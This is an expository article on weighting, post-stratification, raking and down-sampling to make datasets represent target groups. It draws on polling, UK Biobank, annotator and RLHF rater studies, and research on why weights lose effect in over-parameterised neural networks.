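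Weighting (or, for the images, weighted sampling) helped most when one group was very scarce. It had little effect on the student and census data, and it increased the error on the book reviews. Even where it helped, it helped less than training on a dataset with a better mix of groups. This fits a proof in the paper that, for a fixed number of examples and a given target, the most precise estimate comes from collecting each group in proportion to its target share times the standard deviation of its losses. When the groups' losses are equally variable, that means collecting the target mix and using no weights.

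The error model described the general trends, but its parameters were hard to estimate precisely. In one test, Rolf and colleagues fitted it to 5,000 book reviews, half of history books and half of fantasy. They then used it to choose the mix of reviews in a larger dataset, aiming to minimize the higher of the two groups' errors. On average, the resulting mixes worked better than population shares or equal shares. But when the new dataset had 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of history reviews ranged from 0.002% to 82% over ten repetitions.

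Contrary to the model's assumption, more data also didn't always help. In one collection of skin lesion images, a single study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 showed benign lesions. Leaving that study out improved performance on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 1 means that the classifier ranks every malignant lesion above every benign one.

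Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, also found that such curves were unstable, and looked for a way to predict when a group's share matters. They fine-tuned classifiers on eleven mixes of each pair of groups, again keeping the training set size fixed. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether its training data contained no older patients or only older patients. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none from that source. Neither a group's scarcity in the original training data nor a low starting accuracy reliably predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share.

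A better predictor was how differently the model represented the two groups internally, among examples with the same label. In a simple demonstration, a model that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even worked on digits in a colour absent from its training data, because colour is irrelevant to the task, but it did not work on unfamiliar digits. In two large radiology models, the representations differed more by type of image than by gender or ethnicity. Balancing the view or procedure raised the average accuracy across groups by about 3 percentage points, while balancing gender or race had little effect.

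A developer with a trained model can measure this separation before deciding which groups to balance. So far, the method has been tested mainly on yes-or-no classification with two groups at a time. The grouping can also hide differences. Alloula and colleagues point out that a model insensitive to the mix of white and non-white patients may still be sensitive to the mix of more specific ethnic groups.

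## When can weights make a sample stand for a population?

Weights can give a group its intended share of a dataset, but the group's members in the dataset may differ from those outside it. In 1936, for example, the magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to a mail-in poll and predicted that Alf Landon would easily defeat Franklin Roosevelt, who then won every state except Maine and Vermont. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* that most of the people who replied owned cars or telephones or subscribed to the magazine, and relatively few such people supported Roosevelt. Statisticians now often correct samples like this with post-stratification or raking.

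### Post-stratification and raking

Post-stratification starts by dividing the population into cells that don't overlap, such as women under 40. The statistician looks up each cell's share of the population, usually in a census, and computes the average answer among the respondents in each cell. The estimate for the whole population is the average of these cell averages, with each cell counted in proportion to its population share:

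estimate = Σ (population share of cell × average answer in cell).

Weighting each respondent by the usual ratio, the cell's population share divided by its sample share, gives the same result.

The method requires the population share of every combination of attributes, such as women under 40 with a degree. Published statistics often give only the totals for each attribute, such as the number of women and the number of people under 40. Raking needs only these totals. It adjusts the weights to match one attribute, then the next, and repeats until the weighted sample matches all the totals.

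Suppose 100 people answer a survey, of whom 70 are men and 70 are under 40, but the population is 50% men and 40% under 40. The first step multiplies the men's weights by 50/70 and the women's by 50/30. That corrects the gender totals but leaves too many people under 40, so the second step adjusts the weights by age, which makes the gender totals slightly wrong again.

| | Men under 40 | Men 40+ | Women under 40 | Women 40+ | Men | Under 40 |
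|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 70% | 70% |
| Adjusted for gender | 35.7 | 14.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 50% | 69% |
| Adjusted for age | 20.7 | 27.7 | 19.3 | 32.3 | 48.4% | 40% |
| Gender again | 21.4 | 28.6 | 18.7 | 31.3 | 50% | 40.1% |
| Age again | 21.3 | 28.7 | 18.7 | 31.3 | 50% | 40% |
| Final weight per person | 0.43 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 3.13 | | |

Raking matches the totals but not necessarily the combinations. A population of 15% men under 40, 35% older men, 25% women under 40 and 25% older women would have the same totals as the example, but the raked sample would have too many young men and too few young women. Raking can also fail to converge if a combination has no respondents.

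### The assumption behind both methods

Both methods assume that, within each weighted cell, the people in the data resemble those missing from it. If they don't, the estimate can stay wrong even when every cell's share matches the population.

Suppose half of a population is under 40, and a dataset contains the opinions of everyone on a platform used by 80% of the younger half and 20% of the older half. Younger people then make up 80% of the dataset, so post-stratification gives each younger user a weight of 0.625 and each older user a weight of 2.5. In the population, 60% of younger people and 30% of older people support a policy, so the true figure is 45%. Younger users are typical of their age group. The table shows three possibilities for the older users.

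| Support among older users / older non-users | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 30% | 54% | 45% | 45% |
| 50% / 25% | 58% | 55% | 45% |
| 70% / 20% | 62% | 65% | 45% |

The weights remove the whole error in the first row and 3 of 13 points in the second. In the third, they increase the error because they give more influence to older users who are very unlike other older people. The developer would use the same weights in all three cases, and nothing in the dataset shows which case applies.

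The error that remains in a cell is

share of the cell missing from the data × (average among those present − average among those missing).

For older people in the second row, this is 0.8 × (50 − 25) = 20 points, which contributes 10 points to the total because they are half the population. When a dataset contains only a small fraction of a population, the first factor is close to 1, so nearly all the difference between those present and those missing remains.

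Collecting more responses in the same way does not remove this error. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination among adults in India with official records from May to September 2021. The larger survey typically had 25,000 respondents and used weights, but its error averaged 37%, compared with 14% for the smaller survey, which had about 2,700 respondents. Both overstated how many people had received a first dose.

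Dividing the population into smaller cells can make the assumption more plausible if the extra attributes are related to the answers. Older people with the same education and politics probably resemble each other more than older people in general do. But smaller cells contain fewer respondents.

### Xbox users and the 2012 election

Wang and colleagues dealt with this problem in a poll of 345,858 users of the Xbox gaming platform, conducted in the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the respondents but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the respondents but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

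The researchers formed cells from every combination of sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. This gave 176,256 cells with an average of about two respondents each, so simple averages within cells would have been useless. They instead used multilevel regression, which estimates each cell from the patterns for its separate attributes. The estimate for an older woman in Ohio, for example, draws on the answers of other women, other older people and other Ohioans. They then weighted each cell's estimate by the cell's share of the 101,638 voters in the 2008 exit polls.

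The day before the election, the estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote was off by 0.6 percentage points. Across the 50 states and Washington, DC, the median error was 1.8 points. Even for women aged 65 and over, very few of whom use an Xbox, the estimate of his share was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

This is strong evidence that weighting can work on a very skewed sample, although it comes from a single election. The weighting also depended on unusually good information about the respondents. Party and past vote are closely related to how people vote, so people within a cell probably had similar voting preferences.

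Weights for age and gender alone might not have been enough. An age group might have 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, all loyal to their party's candidate. If 20 of the Democrats stop answering polls after their candidate does badly in a debate, measured support for that candidate falls from 50% to 44%, though nobody has changed their mind. Weights for party can correct this, but weights for age can't, because everyone in the group gets the same weight.

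Similarly, in a follow-up on the Xbox panel, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted for party and attributed much of the movement in the 2012 polls to changes in who responded. *The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, also found that campaign events changed the mix of respondents more than they changed people's voting intentions. Gelman reports strong evidence of the same bias in 2016. A developer who weights web text by its authors' age or gender usually has no variable as informative as party or past vote.

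### When weighting made predictions worse

*Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues, 2019) tested weights on the inputs to a predictive model. The researchers used tweets by 6.06 million people in 2,041 US counties to predict four outcomes for each county: deaths from heart disease, suicides, life satisfaction, and the share of adults in poor or fair health. The model's inputs came from the average word use of each county's Twitter users. The researchers had to infer the users' age, gender, income and education from their tweets, and then weighted the users so that these attributes matched the county's census figures.

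The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, averaged over the four tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions followed the actual differences between counties perfectly.

| Weights based on | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| No weights | 0.640 |
| Age | 0.487 |
| Income | 0.599 |
| Gender | 0.641 |
| Education | 0.648 |
| All four, with raking | 0.541 |
| Income, after the repairs described below | 0.677 |

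Only weighting by education clearly improved the results, and weighting by age worsened them the most. One cause was that the inferred attributes clustered too closely around the average. In the typical county, the estimated median age of Twitter users was 22, while national surveys suggested about 29. This left too few users in the older age brackets, so the weights for those brackets became too large. The other cause was that some counties had only 100 users to divide among ten or more age or income brackets.

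The researchers therefore adjusted the inferred attributes so that their distribution matched surveys of Twitter users, merged neighbouring brackets until each contained at least 50 people, and added ten imaginary users with the county's census mix to each county's counts. Suppose a county has 100 users, only one of whom is in an income bracket that contains 20% of residents. That user would have a weight of 20. Two of the ten imaginary users fall in the same bracket, so it now has 3 of 110 users, or 2.7%, and the weight falls to 7.3. As with clipping, this reduces noise but leaves the correction incomplete.

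With these repairs, the correlation for life satisfaction rose from 0.445 to 0.542, but the correlation for suicide rose only from 0.614 to 0.626. The researchers chose the settings by comparing results on the same four outcomes, so the gains may be smaller on other outcomes.

### Volunteers in UK Biobank

UK Biobank, a research database of health and genetic information, invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 to take part, and 5.5% did. van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, compared 491,268 of these volunteers with 687,491 census records for the same ages and areas. They estimated each volunteer's probability of taking part from attributes such as birth year, education, employment, region, home ownership and self-reported health, and from pairs of these attributes. Each volunteer's weight was inversely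 proportional to that probability. If the probability is the share of people with each combination of attributes who took part, this method gives the same weights as post-stratification.

| | Census | Volunteers | Weighted volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Own their home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| Retired | 24.9% | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| Have a degree or equivalent | 27.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% |

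The relationships between these attributes were also biased among the volunteers. Those born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger volunteers to report poor health, while the census showed the opposite. On average, the weights removed 87% of the bias in relationships between yes-or-no attributes.

That test favoured the weights because it used the same attributes as they did. When the researchers left out both attributes in a relationship and recalculated the weights, the new weights still removed about 69% of the bias. This figure better indicates how the weights perform on things a census doesn't record, although the omitted attributes were related to others that remained, as education is to employment. The weights may work less well for traits such as personality, which could affect who volunteers but is not in the census.

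The correction greatly reduced precision. The effective sample size averaged about 157,000, or 32% of the original, so typical random errors were about 1.8 times as large as those from a representative sample of the original size. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* describes the same loss of precision in genetics. Weighting changed many of the estimated effects of genetic variants on 19 traits, but the larger random errors made new variants harder to detect.

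### People who label the data

A dataset can represent the authors of its texts well and still reflect the opinions of an unrepresentative group of annotators, the people who label the texts. When annotators disagree about whether a post is offensive, the mix of annotators affects what a model learns.

Suppose two types of people, A and B, each make up half the population. A certain post offends 30% of A and 70% of B, or 50% of everyone. If two-thirds of the annotators are A, only 43% of the labels will be "offensive", and a model trained on them will tend to score the post too low. The error of 6.7 points is the annotators' excess share of A (16.7 points) multiplied by the difference between the two types' rates of offense (40 points).

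*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes population-aligned instance replication (PAIR), which copies labels from underrepresented types of annotators. In this example, post-stratification gives A's labels a weight of 0.5/0.667, or 0.75, and B's a weight of 0.5/0.333, or 1.5. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 makes them 1 and 2, so each A label appears once and each B label twice.

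Multiplying the weights matters because PAIR rounds them to whole numbers. Weights of 0.8 and 1.4 would both round to 1 and correct nothing. Multiplying them by five first gives 4 and 7, which keeps the ratio but makes the dataset much larger.

The researchers tested PAIR in a simulation based on 3,000 real tweets. Each tweet came with labels from 15 annotators for offensive language and hate speech, and the researchers drew 12 of the 15 at random. The simulation treated the share of these 12 who called a tweet offensive as the starting probability, then lowered it for type A and raised it for type B by between 5 and 30 percentage points. This produced four datasets:

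| Dataset | Labels per tweet from A | Labels per tweet from B |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, fewer labels | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, same number of labels | 9 | 3 |
| PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa five times on each dataset. One measure was calibration, which is how close the model's predicted probability came to the share of the 12 real annotators who had applied the label. For offensive language, the models trained on unbalanced data became worse calibrated as the difference between the two types grew. The PAIR models did about as well as those trained on representative data.

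The datasets made little difference to the second measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of offensive tweets a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A prediction that shifts from 70% to 63% is worse but gives the same yes-or-no answer, so a developer who checks only the answers could miss the effect of unrepresentative annotators.

For hate speech, PAIR did not improve either measure on the full set of tweets. The researchers think this is because hate speech was rare, at 16.7% of the labels. Results were more encouraging on tweets that split the annotators fairly evenly, where the choice of annotators probably matters most.

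The simulation shows that PAIR can work when its assumption holds. Annotator type was the only systematic reason for type A and type B annotators to disagree, so the three type B annotators on each tweet resembled the missing type B annotators. Real annotators of the same age or gender may have little else in common.

### People who rate a model's answers

Chatbot developers also collect preferences. They ask raters to compare two answers to the same question, then train the model to be more likely to produce answers like the ones the raters chose. In this approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the choice of raters can affect how the chatbot behaves.

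Whether the raters should match the population depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. If raters only extend the designers' own judgments to more cases, being representative does not matter in itself. If they supply evidence that the designers lack, the pool needs people who have that evidence. If they have authority of their own, like a small legislature, the case for matching the population is much stronger. Even then, a developer might give a small minority more influence than its share of the population would give it.

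Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested two ways to make training data more representative of US adults. Both start from PRISM, a public dataset with 57,750 usable comparisons from 1,394 raters. The first method selected a panel of 145 raters by lottery, subject to quotas for seven attributes such as age, education and religion, and trained only on the panel's 5,737 comparisons. The second kept all the comparisons and weighted each rater by the probability of being selected for such a panel. On average over all possible panels, the two methods have the same training loss.

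GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped write. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the weighted version beat the version trained on all the unweighted data in 52.0% of comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.6 to 53.4%. The panel version beat it in 61.8%.

The benefit of weighting was therefore small, and part of it may have come from limiting the influence of prolific raters. The weighted method gave them no more influence than others with the same selection probability, while the unweighted baseline counted every comparison equally. The panel's larger advantage is also hard to interpret, because the researchers trained on only one panel and only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States. The other members matched US quotas, but a 30-year-old British graduate may not share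 the views of a 30-year-old American graduate.

Screening annotators can cause a similar problem. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI chose annotators who often agreed with each other when it trained an earlier model. If a company removes the people in each group who disagree with the majority, group weights can't restore their views.

Weighting can also change how developers judge finished models. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 chatbots in conversations on topics they chose. They recruited similar numbers from 22 demographic groups, then used multilevel regression and census weights to rank the chatbots overall, much as the Xbox study did. On average, a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared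 with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked second among British people aged 18 to 34 but tenth among those aged 55 and over. A ranking based mainly on young volunteers would have overstated the model's popularity with the public.

Population weights don't always give the best estimate. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models simulate the opinions of demographic groups and combined the results into an estimate for the whole population. Equal weights worked better overall than population weights, partly because the simulations were less accurate for the groups with the largest weights. Population weights are right for combining accurate group estimates, but when the estimates are wrong, other weights may happen to produce a smaller error.

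### Do demographics predict opinions well enough?

A common objection to all these methods is that age, gender and ethnicity are weak predictors of how a person will label a text. If so, giving underrepresented groups more weight makes the data noisier without making it much more representative.

Several studies support this. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variance in sexism labels to differences between the tweets, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers harmful posts about US elections, most links between annotators' demographics and their labels were weak, and the strongest involved political ideology. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) found that knowing which individual had labeled an item was more useful for predicting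 the label than knowing that person's demographics.

However, *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that demographics helped to predict labels for toxic content on a dataset where an earlier study had found no benefit. The 92% figure also leaves room for groups to disagree about less clear-cut tweets, because much of the variance between tweets comes from some being plainly sexist and others plainly not. In the same study, the odds that a Black annotator would label a tweet as sexist were 5.5 times those for a white annotator.

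Even a weak link between group and label can justify weights if there is enough data. Suppose 45% of group A and 55% of group B would call a post offensive, the groups are equally large in the population, and A provides 75% of the labels. The unweighted estimate is then 2.5 points too low. Weights remove this bias but reduce the effective sample size by a quarter. Weighting therefore raises the typical total error from 5.6 to 5.8 points with 100 labels, but lowers it from 3.0 to 1.8 with 1,000.

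A stronger form of the objection is that attitudes matter more than demographics. If annotators are unusually tolerant of insults compared with other people of the same age, gender and education, weighting on those attributes leaves the bias in place. Eckman and colleagues recommend first identifying which characteristics affect both people's willingness to annotate and the labels they choose, then collecting data on those characteristics from the annotators. To weight on attitudes, the developer would also need to know how common they are in the population, which would take a high-quality survey because censuses don't measure tolerance of insults.

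## Why can discarding data work better than weighting it?

In several experiments with neural networks, models trained on a small balanced subset did much better on scarce groups than models trained on all the data with weights, even though down-sampling is in theory the worst of the three corrections. In the 10,000-document dataset, it discards 8,000 documents to reach the same expected loss as weighting, and its effective sample size is 2,000, compared with 3,600 for weighting.

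The difference appears mainly in over-parameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit every training example. A small model can't fit them all, so the weights determine which examples it gets wrong. Once an over-parameterised model fits every example, no training errors remain to trade off against each other.

### How weights lose their effect

The mechanism is easiest to see in logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of an example by a parameter, adds up the results, and chooses a class by whether the total is above or below zero. The further the total is from zero, the more confident the prediction. Suppose a boundary between the classes puts every training example on the correct side. Multiplying all the parameters by ten leaves the boundary in place but makes every prediction more confident, which lowers the loss on every example. Training can always lower the loss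 further in this way, so the parameters keep growing.

For an example well on the correct side, the loss is approximately e^(−s × d), where d is its distance from the boundary and s is the steepness, meaning how fast confidence rises with distance. A weight w multiplies this loss, and

w × e^(−s × d) = e^(−s × (d − ln(w)/s)).

The weight therefore has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by ln(w)/s. For a weight of 9, the shift is 2.2 when s is 1 and 0.022 when s is 100. As training continues, s grows and the shift shrinks towards zero.

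Suppose that, on a single feature, the nearest negative example is at 0 and the nearest positive example is at 4. The positive class is rare, so the developer gives it a weight of 9. For these two examples alone, the threshold with the lowest loss is:

| Steepness | Threshold without weights | Threshold with a weight of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.99 |

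The threshold of 2 is the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) builds on a 2017 proof by Soudry and colleagues that gradient descent on separable data approaches this boundary. The boundary depends only on where the examples lie. Weights don't move them, and oversampling only adds copies in the same places, so neither changes the final boundary.

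Down-sampling can change the boundary because it can remove the examples that determine it. If the developer discards the negative example at 0 and the next one is at −2, the threshold moves from 2 to 1. Discarding an example amounts to giving it a weight of zero, and the result about weights holds only for positive weights. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) use this argument in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* to explain why down-sampling can work without any limit on the size of the parameters. A random sample of the larger class also tends to extend less far towards the rare class than the full set does, so the boundary usually moves in favour of the rare class.

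### Cats, dogs and weights of 256 to 1

The proof covers linear models. Byrd and Lipton tested whether ordinary neural networks behave the same way. They trained a network on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256, for 1,000 passes through the data. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but by the end they had no clear effect.

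On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Networks trained with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first uses the majority vote of nine networks for each weighting, which removes some random variation. Still, even extreme weights made little difference to the final predictions. The result also held when the researchers flipped 5% of the training labels.

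The effect of the weights faded slowly, however. The researchers also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, but with the most extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. A developer who stops after three or four passes may therefore still get much of the intended effect of weighting.

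In another test, Byrd and Lipton removed images from one of the two classes. The networks then assigned more test images to the larger class, and weights that should have offset the imbalance did not correct this. This supports down-sampling only indirectly, because they removed images to create an imbalance, not to correct one.

### Shortcuts and memorised exceptions

The same problem can also affect groups within a class. Researchers often use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to train models to recognise blond hair. According to Idrissi and colleagues, 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the training data are blond, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 photographs show blond men. A model can therefore do well on average by using gender as a shortcut. Researchers call such a link between a label and an irrelevant feature a spurious correlation.

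In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes on these photographs. They measured the error rate for each of the four combinations of gender and hair colour, then took the highest. This worst-group error is 100% minus the worst-group accuracy.

| Network and correction | Share of photographs used | Worst-group error |
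|---|---|---|
| Small network, reweighting | 100% | 25.6% |
| Large networks that fit every example, reweighting | 100% | over 60% |
| Large network, down-sampling | 3.4% | 15.1% |

The small reweighted network and the large down-sampled one had almost the same average error, 11.3% and 11.1%. The large reweighted networks classified every blond man in the training data correctly but misclassified most of the new ones.

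Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to the number of examples a network has to memorise. Suppose that in a dataset of 10,000 photographs, gender predicts hair colour correctly in 9,500 and wrongly in 500, and that poor lighting makes the hair colour hard to judge in 10% of all photographs. A large network can fit every photograph by using gender and memorising the 500 exceptions, or by using the hair and memorising the 1,000 unclear photographs. Training favours using gender because it requires less memorisation. Weighting the photographs changes neither number. But if the developer keeps only 500 of the 9,500 photographs that fit the pattern, using gender still requires memorising 500 photographs, while using the hair requires memorising only 100.

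Simulations supported this account. With 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of which fitted the shortcut, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When only half the examples fitted the shortcut, large models did better than all the small ones. Large models also did not worsen worst-group error when the shortcut was a noisier guide than the feature that mattered. They may therefore not harm a group that is scarce but has no misleading shortcut attached to it.

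Down-sampling can also help when there is no shortcut for the model to learn. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) analysed a setting in which the two groups have the same kinds of inputs but different correct answers. They proved that down-sampling the majority improves predictions for the minority when the model is over-parameterised. For small models they prefer weighting, which uses the data more efficiently.

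Maity and colleagues also found that larger models generally did better on the minority, and they cite experiments by Pham and colleagues in which larger networks never harmed the worst-performing group. These results seem to contradict those of Sagawa and colleagues, but the setups differ. Larger models seem to do harm mainly when they can learn an easy shortcut and the developer relies on weighting the data to discourage it.

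### Seven methods on four datasets

Idrissi and colleagues ran a broader comparison on four datasets, each with a known shortcut:

- CelebA, where the shortcut is gender.
- Waterbirds, which consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The background is the shortcut for telling land birds from water birds.
- CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments and the shortcut is a mention of an identity, such as a religion.
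- MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. Words such as "never" are the shortcut for contradictions.

They compared uncorrected training with down-sampling and oversampling, each done by class and by group, and with two more complex methods. Just Train Twice briefly trains one model, then trains a second on data that repeats the examples the first got wrong. Group DRO shifts weight throughout training to the groups with the highest loss. The paper's "reweighting" changes the probability of drawing each example, so it is really oversampling.

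The researchers tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset. They chose the best combination and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on separate validation data. The third column shows the results when they chose only among models with weak regularisation, meaning a small penalty on large parameters and no early stopping.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, averaged over datasets | Change with weak regularisation | Minutes per pass |
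|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 73.5% | −9.4 | 39 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | −9.9 | 74 |
| Down-sampling by class | 69.6% | −8.5 | 19 |
| Oversampling by class | 76.2% | −6.5 | 39 |
| Oversampling by group | 78.4% | −12.0 | 33 |
| Down-sampling by group | 78.8% | −1.5 | 5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | −10.3 | 39 |

With careful tuning, down-sampling by group was only 0.4 points better than oversampling by group, but it needed much less tuning and time. Worst-group accuracy often peaked early under oversampling and then fell as training continued, while it stayed more stable under down-sampling by group. With weak regularisation, oversampling by group dropped to 66.4%, worse than a well-tuned model with no correction.

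Early stopping may work partly because it makes oversampling resemble down-sampling. If training on CelebA draws as many photographs as the dataset contains, with each of the four groups equally likely to be drawn, each blond man appears about 29 times, but only about 43% of the 71,629 non-blond women appear at all.

Group DRO's lead comes from MultiNLI, where it reached 78.0%, compared with 69.6% for oversampling by group and 68.9% for down-sampling by group. Only about 7% of MultiNLI's sentence pairs contain one of the negation words. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that full balancing is too drastic when so few examples involve the shortcut. Down-sampling by group keeps 9,126 of about 206,000 pairs, which leaves the model few examples for learning the rest of the task.

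### Is the maximum margin really the cause?

More recent experiments cast doubt on part of the explanation. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) retrained only the final layer of a network, which is a linear classifier like the one in the proof. Even after ten times the usual number of training steps, the classifier had not reached the maximum-margin boundary. The distance between a group's nearest examples and the boundary also predicted accuracy on that group poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

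Weighted and oversampled models nevertheless failed after much less training. When Hill and colleagues used these methods to balance groups, worst-group accuracy fell sharply on CelebA and CivilComments, and weighting also lowered it on MultiNLI. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, saw similar collapses when they balanced classes. They attribute these collapses to overfitting, because each of a few rare examples has so much influence that the model learns its particular details. That explanation is closer to Sagawa and colleagues' account of memorisation than to the maximum-margin proof, which shows that weights can't work in the limit. Practical failures probably begin long before then.

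### Keeping weights effective

In the logistic example, the weights lose their effect because the steepness keeps growing, so one remedy is to limit the steepness. L2 regularisation does this by penalising large parameters. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training but doesn't penalise large parameters, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also restored some of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton could not say exactly why.

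However, a given weight no longer has a fixed effect. In the earlier table, a weight of 9 moves the threshold to 1.44 if the penalty holds the steepness at 2, but only to 1.89 if the steepness is held at 10. Kimura and Hino likewise note that the strength of the effect depends on settings unrelated to the weights. The developer therefore has to tune the penalty as well as calculate the weights from the target distribution. Sagawa and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation reduced worst-group error in large models but increased average error.

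Early stopping works for the same reason, since it ends training while the weights still affect the model. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally analyzes how the weights' influence changes during training. But the right moment to stop is hard to find without checking accuracy on each group.

A third option is to change the loss. Weights fade because the usual loss shrinks exponentially with distance. Suppose it instead shrank in proportion to 1/(s × d). The total for the two nearest examples, with the threshold at t, would be

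9 / (s × (4 − t)) + 1 / (s × t).

The steepness now divides both terms equally, so it no longer affects where the minimum lies, and the best threshold is always 1. The weight keeps its full effect however long training continues, but the model can still overfit to a few heavily weighted examples. Group DRO, which adjusts the weights during training, also needs regularisation, as its drop of 10.3 points shows.

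Weights can also cause trouble before the model fits the data. An and colleagues constructed an example with two possible solutions, one favoured by each of two groups. The second group makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the data, so each of its examples gets a weight of 6. The solution it favours is the better one for the population. Near that solution, only examples from the second group move the parameter. With a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.5, the two methods behave as follows:

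| | Chance of drawing the second group | Distance from the better solution after such a draw | Average change in squared distance per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 10% | twice as far, on the other side | × 1.30 |
| Resampling | 60% | half as far | × 0.55 |

So resampling stays near the better solution, while reweighting tends to leave it and may settle at the worse one. In this example, reweighting is stable only with a learning rate of at most 1/3, whereas resampling is stable up to 2. An and colleagues also show that reweighting can favour the worse solution at smaller learning rates, because its adjustments are noisier. This supports both oversampling and down-sampling, but only down-sampling avoids repeating rare examples.

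Weights can still be useful. In Ionescu and colleagues' tests on six classifiers, reweighting clearly changed how many positive cases the models missed. But a developer who uses weights should check their effect instead of assuming it.

### What discarding costs

The smallest group sets the size of a fully down-sampled dataset. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images in four groups, but only 56 show water birds on land, so down-sampling by group leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images. If another attribute splits the data into eight groups and the smallest has 20 images, only 160 remain. Down-sampling also discards variety that may be useful for all groups, such as unusual poses, lighting and species.

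With fewer examples, the result also depends more on which ones are kept, but in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, worst-group accuracy didn't vary consistently more between runs with down-sampling by group (standard deviations of 0.8 to 2.3 points) than with oversampling by group (1.0 to 1.9 points). The drawback is clearer in average accuracy. When Hill and colleagues balanced classes, down-sampling consistently had a lower average accuracy than the other methods, and they attribute this to the lack of data.

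Down-sampling can even harm the group it should help if the developer balances classes instead of groups. LaBonte and colleagues balanced only the classes, as developers often do when they have no group labels, and the result depended on which classes contained the small groups.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Larger class, reduced by down-sampling | Land birds, 3,682 to 1,113 | Not blond, 138,503 to 24,267 |
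| Small group of interest | Land birds on water | Blond men |
| Its size before and after | 184 to about 56 | 1,387 to 1,387 |
| Its share of the data before and after | 3.8% to 2.5% | 0.9% to 2.9% |

Down-sampling the larger class on Waterbirds also shrank the small group within it, and worst-group accuracy fell. On CelebA, the small group was in the smaller class, so its share tripled, and down-sampling worked best. Hill and colleagues later found that down-sampling by group, which protects every small group, worked well on Waterbirds too.

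Developers can also combine the methods. LaBonte and colleagues discarded examples from the larger class until it was two or three times the size of the smaller one, then oversampled the smaller class to close the remaining gap. On CivilComments, where the original ratio is 7.85 to 1, a 3-to-1 mixture means drawing each toxic comment about three times as often as each non-toxic comment, instead of almost eight times as often with oversampling alone. The combination gave the best worst-group accuracy on CivilComments (77.6%) and Waterbirds (81.1%). On CelebA, down-sampling alone worked better.

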